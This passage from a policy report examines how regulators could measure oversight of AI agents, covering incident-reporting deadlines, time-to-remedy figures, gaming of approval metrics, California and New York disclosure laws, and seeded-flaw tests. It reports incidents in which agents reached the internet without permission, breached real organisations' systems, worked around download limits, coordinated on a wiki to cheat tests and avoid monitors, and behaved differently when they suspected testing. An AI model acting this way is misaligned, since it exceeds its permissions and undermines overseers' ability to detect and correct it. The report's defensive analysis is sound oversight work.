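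Employees also had warnings sooner than any statistic could have provided them. A team had noticed the agents' messages and internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled the July 5 incident did not know about the messages or understand their significance. OpenAI accepts that it should have responded sooner to some of the early signals. A monthly figure might also have gone unheeded unless someone had already been responsible for acting on it.

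Anthropic took longer to notice its own incidents. After OpenAI's disclosure, it reviewed 141,006 runs of its cybersecurity tests, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In six runs, the earliest in April, its models had reached the internet and gained access to the real systems of three organisations. Anthropic had identified all three incidents by July 24 and published them on July 30. For the earliest incident, the measurement delay was about three months and the publication delay was six days.

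The review missed a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company found it in August while assembling records for METR. Anthropic published it on September 9. Faster publication would have saved days or weeks in these cases, but faster detection could have saved months. Activity totals would probably not have sped up detection, because six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500.

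### Incident reports with fixed deadlines

Incident reports can be much faster than periodic statistics, since a company can file one as soon as it discovers a problem. EU rules require developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents within 15 days and the most severe within two, according to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, report that OpenAI has voluntarily set itself deadlines of six business days for publishing straightforward cases and 12 for those needing a minor investigation. Complex cases, such as those involving other organisations, will take longer.

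An incident report comes too late to prevent the incident it describes, but it can warn people about later ones. OpenAI's disclosure on July 21 warned Anthropic, which started its review two days later and stopped all its cybersecurity tests the same day. If OpenAI had reported the unauthorised internet access of May 26 within 15 days, other developers could have started checking by June 10, about six weeks earlier than they did. A report by then would also have come a month before the Hugging Face breach, and questions from outside might have led OpenAI to take the early signs more seriously.

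It is doubtful that any rule would have required such a report. Later in the summer, independent researchers found that OpenAI's agents had spent about two months using a little-visited German wiki to exchange advice on cheating in tests and avoiding human monitors. Nolan writes that OpenAI confirmed this only after Reuters reported it, and that no US law required disclosure. The European Commission said it had received a report from OpenAI but would not say when. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* notes that the EU's code of practice sets deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm, and that a wiki full of agents' messages doesn't clearly fit either category.

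In September, California's *Executive Order N-9-26* asked officials to consider adding a range of loss-of-control incidents to those that developers must report. This change would bring in more of the small incidents that can precede a serious one. For example, Anthropic's October report describes Claude submitting a sensitive form on a real website and working around limits on what it could download, with minimal real-world effects.

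A deadline that starts when a company discovers an incident also does not speed up discovery. The earliest of the six cases OpenAI disclosed on September 16 dates from the previous October, about eleven months earlier. *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* describes the six as behaviour OpenAI had observed in the last six months. If both dates are right, OpenAI took at least four months to notice the October case, and a six-day deadline would have started only then.

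Counts of incident reports are also a poor guide to trends, because companies find more incidents when they search harder. Anthropic followed its first review with a scan of about 481 million transcripts, from which software selected 9.2 million for Claude to examine. The scan found no further incidents as severe as the first four. A regulator who compared the number of incidents reported before and after July 2026 would still partly be measuring the increase in searching.

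### Direct feeds to a regulator

The confidential reporting that Pistillo and colleagues propose could remove most of the publication delay if a company sent figures to a regulator as it calculated them. If OpenAI had calculated its rate of unauthorised communication every week from May 12 and sent each result the next day, a regulator would have received eight results before the breach.

More frequent figures also produce more false alarms. A regulator might watch 20 figures, each with a 5% chance of crossing its limit by accident whenever it arrives. Half-yearly reports would then produce two false alarms a year, and weekly reports would produce 52. At the earlier inspection cost of 10, checking them all would cost 520 a year instead of 20. Waiting until a figure crossed its limit two weeks in a row would cut the false alarms to about 2.6 a year if errors in successive weeks are unrelated,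 but would add a week's delay.

More frequent figures are worth the effort only if the regulator can act on them quickly. Governor Newsom signed California's order on September 18, 59 days after OpenAI's disclosure, and gave officials another 59 days to recommend changes to the law, which the legislature would then have to pass. The order also gives a state agency until May 2027 to post the criteria for independent organisations that will assess AI developers. Weekly figures would be little better than half-yearly ones if a regulator had to wait for new legislation before responding to a warning. It would already need the power to inspect a company or pause a test when the warning came.

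### The time from an agent's action to a human remedy

Pistillo and colleagues propose a figure that measures delay. It adds up the time from an agent's action to a flag from monitoring software, from the flag to a human review, and from the review to a remedy. They illustrate it with a case OpenAI disclosed, in which an agent contacted an outside chatbot without permission. Software flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes, a person began reviewing it three minutes later, and OpenAI stopped the run 2.5 hours after that.

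The whole process took up to 168 minutes, including 150 for the last step. Even an instant flag would have saved no more than 15 minutes. In August, OpenAI described a rule for the last step that expects staff to pause the activity behind the most severe alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. If a flag took 15 minutes and reached staff immediately, staff following that rule would pause the run within 45 minutes of the agent's action.

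This figure comes closer than approval rates to measuring whether people can still step in, and a company could calculate it every day. Pistillo and colleagues suggest that a sharp rise could alert a government that reviewers are overwhelmed. In their example, an incident produces 5,000 flags and people can review about 50 a week, so clearing the backlog would take about 100 weeks, though they acknowledge that a company could speed up its reviews in an emergency. But people at Anthropic already read only about one in 2,000 flagged transcripts, so a backlog is a useful sign only if it consists of flags that a company intends people to review.

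The more serious weakness is that the figure omits problems nobody flags. OpenAI had software that monitored its models' written reasoning, but the software was not running on the tests that led to the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI estimates that the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. Without monitoring, the agents' activity in those tests would not have counted towards the average until somebody noticed it.

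An average can also hide late discoveries. Suppose a company fixes 99 problems in three hours each and one in 54 days, the time from the first unauthorised internet access to the July 19 alert. The median is still three hours, and the mean is only about 16 hours. A regulator should therefore also ask for the longest times, counted from the agent's action even when the company discovers the problem much later.

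Staff investigated the June 27 alert and decided not to stop the test, so a company could record the alert as resolved the same day. If a company later finds it was wrong to dismiss an alert, it should restate the figure and count the time from the original action.

### Decisions that can wait

Defenders of periodic statistics can reply that many decisions are slow too. A legislature that sets next year's inspection budget needs to know roughly how much activity there is and how fast it is growing, and a figure six months old may be good enough. The legislature can also adjust the figure for its age. If a six-month-old figure is 100 million unsupervised actions a month, and activity has been doubling every six months, the current monthly total is about 200 million.

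The adjustment depends on the growth rate staying the same. If activity now doubles only once a year, the true total is about 141 million, and if it doubles every four months, about 283 million. Any of these totals could justify hiring more inspectors, so the adjusted figure is good enough for setting budgets. But it cannot give early warning of a sudden change, because the calculation assumes that there has not been one.

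| Decision | Delay it can bear | Best source |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping a test or a run | Minutes | Live monitoring, with the time to remedy as a check on it |
| Looking for the same weakness at other companies | Days | Incident reports |
| Inspecting a company or issuing an emergency order | Days to weeks | A direct feed, incident reports |
| Choosing occupations for retraining | Months | Usage records alongside payroll data and employers' reports |
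| Setting inspection budgets and technical standards | Up to a year | Half-yearly or yearly statistics |
| Writing statutes | A year or more | Several years of statistics |

Legislators can accept the longest delay in figures while they draft a statute, but the statute then stays in force for years. If they base a limit on data that is twelve months old, and the law takes effect a year later, activity that doubles every six months will have grown sixteen-fold since the data was collected. A limit meant to catch the few largest users of agents could then apply to thousands of ordinary firms. Legislators could instead let an agency update the limit with each new report, or set it as a number of failures per million actions, which need not rise as total activity grows.

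## Testing whether reporting changes conduct or only paperwork

A legal limit on a figure gives companies a reason to improve that figure, but the cheapest way to do so may not change how they supervise agents. Research on employment law and monetary policy helps explain how this happens.

The sociologist Lauren Edelman studied how employers responded to civil rights laws that banned discrimination without spelling out what employers had to do. Employers adopted visible procedures such as written policies, grievance offices and training. As these became normal practice, judges increasingly accepted them as evidence of compliance, often without asking whether they worked. Such symbolic compliance doesn't require anyone to lie. Compliance staff may sincerely believe in the procedures, and a regulator may have little else to look at.

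The British economist Charles Goodhart made a related point about monetary policy in 1975, that a statistical pattern tends to break down when officials use it for control. Under Goodhart's law, a measure becomes less useful once people benefit from changing it. A high share of agent actions approved by people may be a fair sign of close supervision while nobody judges firms by it. Once a regulator rewards a high share, firms that supervise their agents badly have a reason to produce one too. The share can then rise without better supervision, and Edelman's account explains why regulators and courts might accept the higher figure.

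### Raising the approved share without reading more

Suppose a regulator judges the refund shop by the share of tool calls that a person approves, currently 50 of 1,200, or 4%. The manager adds a pop-up that asks an employee to confirm each request before the agent closes it. The employee clicks it 200 times a day without reading anything, and the approved share rises to 21%.

The manager can go further by combining the three lookups into a single tool call, which cuts the day's total to 800. She can also define "agent" narrowly, declaring that small refunds are ordinary automation because they follow a fixed rule. Then only the 50 large requests count.

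| Change (each added to the ones above it) | Tool calls counted | Calls approved | Approved share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,200 | 50 | 4% |
| One unread confirmation per request | 1,200 | 250 | 21% |
| Three lookups combined into one call | 800 | 250 | 31% |
| Small refunds no longer counted as agent work | 200 | 100 | 50% |

The share has risen twelvefold, but the employee still examines only the 50 large refunds. If she spends a minute on each, the shop pays for 50 minutes of her time a day in every row.

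Counting requests instead of tool calls would not solve the problem, because the shop can split tasks. People approve something in 50 of the 200 requests, or 25%. If the shop opened two requests for each large refund, one for the item and one for the delivery charge, the share would rise to 100 of 250, or 40%, even though an employee could approve both at once. Splitting can also avoid approval altogether, since an agent could refund the $80 kettle in two payments of $40, each under the $50 limit.

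A regulator could ask for the median time people spend on each approval, which would fall from a minute to about a second once people began confirming without reading. But the shop could then disable the approval button for the first ten seconds. A company whose customers were switching to auto-approval could hide that trend with similar changes.

Scores that outsiders compile from company documents can have the same problem. *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* (Simons, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) presents indicators for companies that deploy agents and tries them on Microsoft's public documents. The contributions it recognises include guidance that encourages users to keep a person involved. A company could publish such guidance without knowing whether any customer follows it.

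### California's inventory of high-risk systems

No government has yet required firms to report figures on AI agents for long enough to show how they respond, so the best evidence comes from disclosure rules for other automated systems. A California law signed in 2023 requires an annual inventory of state agencies' "high-risk" systems, which assist or replace human decisions with significant effects on people, such as those about jobs, housing or parole. According to the California Department of Technology's *High-Risk Automated Decision System* (2025), the department emailed 204 agencies for the first inventory and sent weekly reminders. It received 198 replies, none of which reported a high-risk system.

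The response rate among California agencies was very high, but their answer that they used no high-risk AI was wrong. The corrections department had previously reported using software to predict how people would behave after release. The employment department had used a fraud detection system that paused benefits for 600,000 Californians in the last week of 2020. When asked whether these systems qualified, the state's chief technology officer said that agencies were responsible for interpreting the law and that he knew only what they reported, according to CalMatters' *State claims there’s zero high-risk AI in California government*.

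Johnson reports in *California Admits Using High-Risk AI* that the second inventory, released in June 2026, listed six high-risk systems in use. One was COMPAS, which the corrections department has used for at least a decade to score how likely prisoners are to reoffend. The technology department said it found more systems because it had examined agencies' replies more thoroughly, including by meeting with the agencies and questioning them. It also reviewed six other systems that had at first appeared high-risk and concluded they were not.

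The rise from zero to six therefore reflects better checking much more than any growth in use, and it is weak evidence that reporting changed what agencies do. According to the second inventory, California State University stopped using a language model to review job applications, but Johnson does not indicate that the reporting law was the reason.

The inventory still omits a lot. The law exempts the courts and the University of California, and the second report leaves out Poppy, an AI assistant for state employees that can draft documents and build custom AI tools. Poppy may not meet the definition of high-risk, but a legislator who wanted to know how much AI the state uses would need a broader count.

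New York City also relies on its agencies to report their own AI tools, City & State (2026) reported in August after a follow-up review by the state comptroller. A city spokesperson replied that the latest annual list, from March, contained a record number of tools. Given California's experience, the record could reflect more tools, fuller reporting or both.

### New York City's law on hiring software

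New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, is a similar test for private employers. Those that use software to help decide whom to hire or promote must have an independent auditor check it for race and gender bias each year, publish the results and notify applicants. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators acted as job seekers, checked 391 employers and found audits from 18 (5%) and notices from 13 (3%). *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) cites a separate count of 19 audits published in the law's first six months.

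These numbers don't show that the other 373 employers broke the law. The law applies only if an employer relies on the software's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Each employer decides whether that describes its own hiring, so two employers could use identical software and only one would have to publish an audit. The law firm Fisher Phillips writes that the law doesn't cover employers as long as human managers play the predominant role.

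An employer that posts nothing might also have no such software, be unaware of the law, or have completed an audit and kept it private. The study calls this "null compliance". Researchers can count the employers that visibly comply, but they cannot tell how many of the rest are breaking the law. A rule that let each company decide whether its software was an agent would cause the same problem.

The audits that employers did publish may also give too favourable a picture. In nearly all of them, the software selected the less successful group at no less than 80% of the rate for the most successful group, a common rule of thumb in US discrimination cases. The software may be fair, but employers with worse results had a reason not to publish them. The city's fines could reach at most $547,500 a year, while a discrimination case could cost much more. Operators of agents may likewise avoid counting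 failures for fear of lawsuits.

Selective publication can badly distort figures on agents. If 50 of 100 firms supervise their agents well, and 40 of those publish their results but only two of the others do, 95% of the published results will be good.

A December 2025 audit by the New York State Comptroller called the city's enforcement of the law "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had reviewed 32 companies that had published bias audits and found little non-compliance. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the comptroller's staff found 17 potential violations in the same group, concerning the quality of the audits, their data and methods, the auditors' independence and the way companies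 posted the results.

This is close to what Edelman described, since companies had published the required document and the department responsible for enforcement had largely accepted it. But the violations are only potential, and the department says it has no evidence of widespread non-compliance. It relies mainly on complaints, which are a poor guide to compliance. Most of the comptroller's test calls to the city's complaint line never reached the department, and one caller was told to complain to the employer.

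The law did change some conduct. Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reported that some employers had stopped using the software, although the city had not yet taken any enforcement action. Whether applicants benefited depends on whether the managers who replaced the software were less biased. *Null Compliance* concludes that researchers cannot tell whether the law has reduced discrimination or increased it. To find out, the city would have needed hiring results from before the law took effect, including those from employers that never published an audit.

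### Approval without independent judgment

An employer can sincerely say that its managers make the hiring decisions even if the managers nearly always follow the software. Anthropic's trial shows how strong such influence can be. 86% of the time, the professional analysts chose the option that researchers had randomly assigned their agent to favour. Pistillo and colleagues point out that the analysts did not know the agent was steering them.

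Some of that agreement would have happened by chance. With two options, an analyst who ignored the agent would match its assigned choice half the time. Agreement of 86% would then mean that the agent determined about 72% of the choices and that half of the remaining 28% matched by chance. With more options, chance would explain less of the agreement.

With only 50 participants, the trial's 86% figure could be off by up to about ten percentage points. The analysts also did only one kind of work, with one company's agent. Most importantly, the agent's option was not necessarily wrong, so the trial measured the agent's influence rather than the analysts' ability to catch mistakes. An analyst who accepts a defensible method might still reject a bad one. Anthropic's separate test with dangerous commands is better evidence about mistakes, and only 13.6% of testers refused in that test.

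The trial does show that a company cannot prove a person judged independently by recording that they made the final choice. Asking people whether the agent influenced them may not help either. The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, describes an experiment in which researchers gave estate agents listings with manipulated prices. The estate agents' judgments followed those prices as closely as students' did, but unlike the students, most of them denied it. The article also describes a study of 50 professional mammogram readers, in which the six most skilled found fewer of the difficult cancers when they used an automated aid. Six people are too few to generalise from, but the result is a reason to test experienced reviewers instead of assuming that expertise protects them.

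### Counting the flaws that reviewers miss

Planted-error tests, also called seeded-flaw tests, can show when reviewers approve things without checking them. In the refund shop, a tester could submit 100 false claims, 25 of them for more than $50. Suppose the employee catches 80% of the false claims she reads.

| What the shop does | Approved share of tool calls | False claims caught |
|---|---|---|
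| Employee reads only large claims | 4% | 20 of 100 |
| The same, plus an unread confirmation for every request | 21% | 20 of 100 |
| Employee reads every claim before approving the payment | 17% | 80 of 100 |

Judged by approvals, the shop with the unread confirmations looks better than the one that reads every claim. The seeded-flaw test ranks them correctly.

Pistillo and colleagues propose such tests for AI companies. A tester would plant flaws throughout the agents' work, such as a code change with a hidden backdoor, and measure the share that both the monitoring software and the human reviewers miss. For decisions that a company reserves for people, the tester would plant flawed proposals and count how many of those proposals people override.

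US regulators already require comparable tests in other fields. The Transportation Security Administration projects images of fictitious weapons onto airport screeners' live X-ray feeds and measures how often the screeners spot them. Clinical laboratories must process test samples alongside those from real patients, without being told the known results, or face sanctions. Regulators can therefore run such tests routinely. At AI companies, the tests would carry an additional risk, because a planted backdoor that nobody catches is a real danger until the tester removes it.

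The volume of agent activity also makes testing difficult. At Anthropic, people read only about 50 of the 100,000 transcripts that software flags each week, so a flaw planted at random would almost never reach a human reviewer. That is an important result about the whole system, but it would reveal little about how carefully the reviewers read. To measure that, a tester could place two flawed transcripts among each week's 50. A year of tests would produce about 100 results, enough to estimate the share of planted flaws that reviewers catch to within ten percentage points.

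The main weakness is that people behave differently when they suspect a test. Pistillo and colleagues acknowledge this and add that AI models do too, so the results probably overstate how well reviewers and monitoring software perform in ordinary work. For example, reviewers might catch 90% of flaws when they suspect a test and 40% when they don't. If they suspected half of the planted flaws, the measured catch rate would be 65%. A regulator using that rate would expect 35 of 100 real flaws to get through, but 60 would.

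Testers can reduce the bias by planting realistic flaws at unpredictable times. Testing less often may also help, but it makes the estimate less precise. With 25 results instead of 100, the margin of error doubles to about 20 percentage points. The bias would shrink most if reviewers could not tell a planted flaw from a real one. A reviewer who thought any transcript might be a test would then have a reason to read every transcript carefully.

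Goodhart's law also applies to these tests. A company that chose the flaws for its own test could make them obvious, or train its reviewers to recognise the few types it used. Someone outside the company should therefore choose the flaws and change them regularly. Auditors working under California's new standards for independent AI audits, which CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* describes, might eventually be able to do this. If the flaws are varied and unfamiliar, the company's easiest way to improve its result may be to review better, whereas there are easier ways to improve an approval share.

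### What imperfect reports can still do

Defenders of early reporting can accept most of this criticism and still argue that flawed reports are better than none. An agency that waited for a perfect measure of agent activity would have no staff with experience in checking one. California's experience supports this point about practice. Its technology department began by emailing a form, and a year later it was questioning agencies about their answers.

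Reports also create a record that others can contradict. CalMatters could challenge California's claim of zero because the claim was public and the corrections department had already described its software elsewhere. In New York, the comptroller could find flaws in companies' bias audits because the companies had published them.

The argument that reporting exposes silent firms is weaker, because it depends on knowing who should have reported. California started with a list of 204 agencies, so its first report could name the six that had not replied, including the Secretary of State. New York has no list of covered employers and no central collection of audits, so employers that publish bear most of the burden and silent ones attract little attention.

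A rule for agents could avoid this by requiring every firm above a certain size to file a report. Firms that say they run no agents would also have to file, and explain why they say so. If New York had required such a report from the 373 employers without a posted audit, inspectors could have checked a random 50. Ten false reports among those 50 would suggest about 75 in total, probably between 35 and 115. To make the same check today, inspectors would have to establish the facts about each employer from scratch.

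Bad reports do harm if officials believe them. If every company files a reassuring report whatever the truth, the reports contain no information. The regulator in the earlier example would lose an extra 4 per case by relying on them instead of inspecting every company, plus the cost of producing the reports.

The record so far suggests that reports improve when someone checks them, not simply with time. California's inventory improved after one year because officials questioned the agencies. In New York, the comptroller's audit covered almost two years of enforcement and still found basic faults. The city has agreed to adopt ten of the comptroller's 13 recommendations in full, including closer reviews of bias audits. But according to Timko and Schmidt, it declined to set up a process for finding violations that nobody has complained about, so employers that publish nothing still have little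 reason to start.
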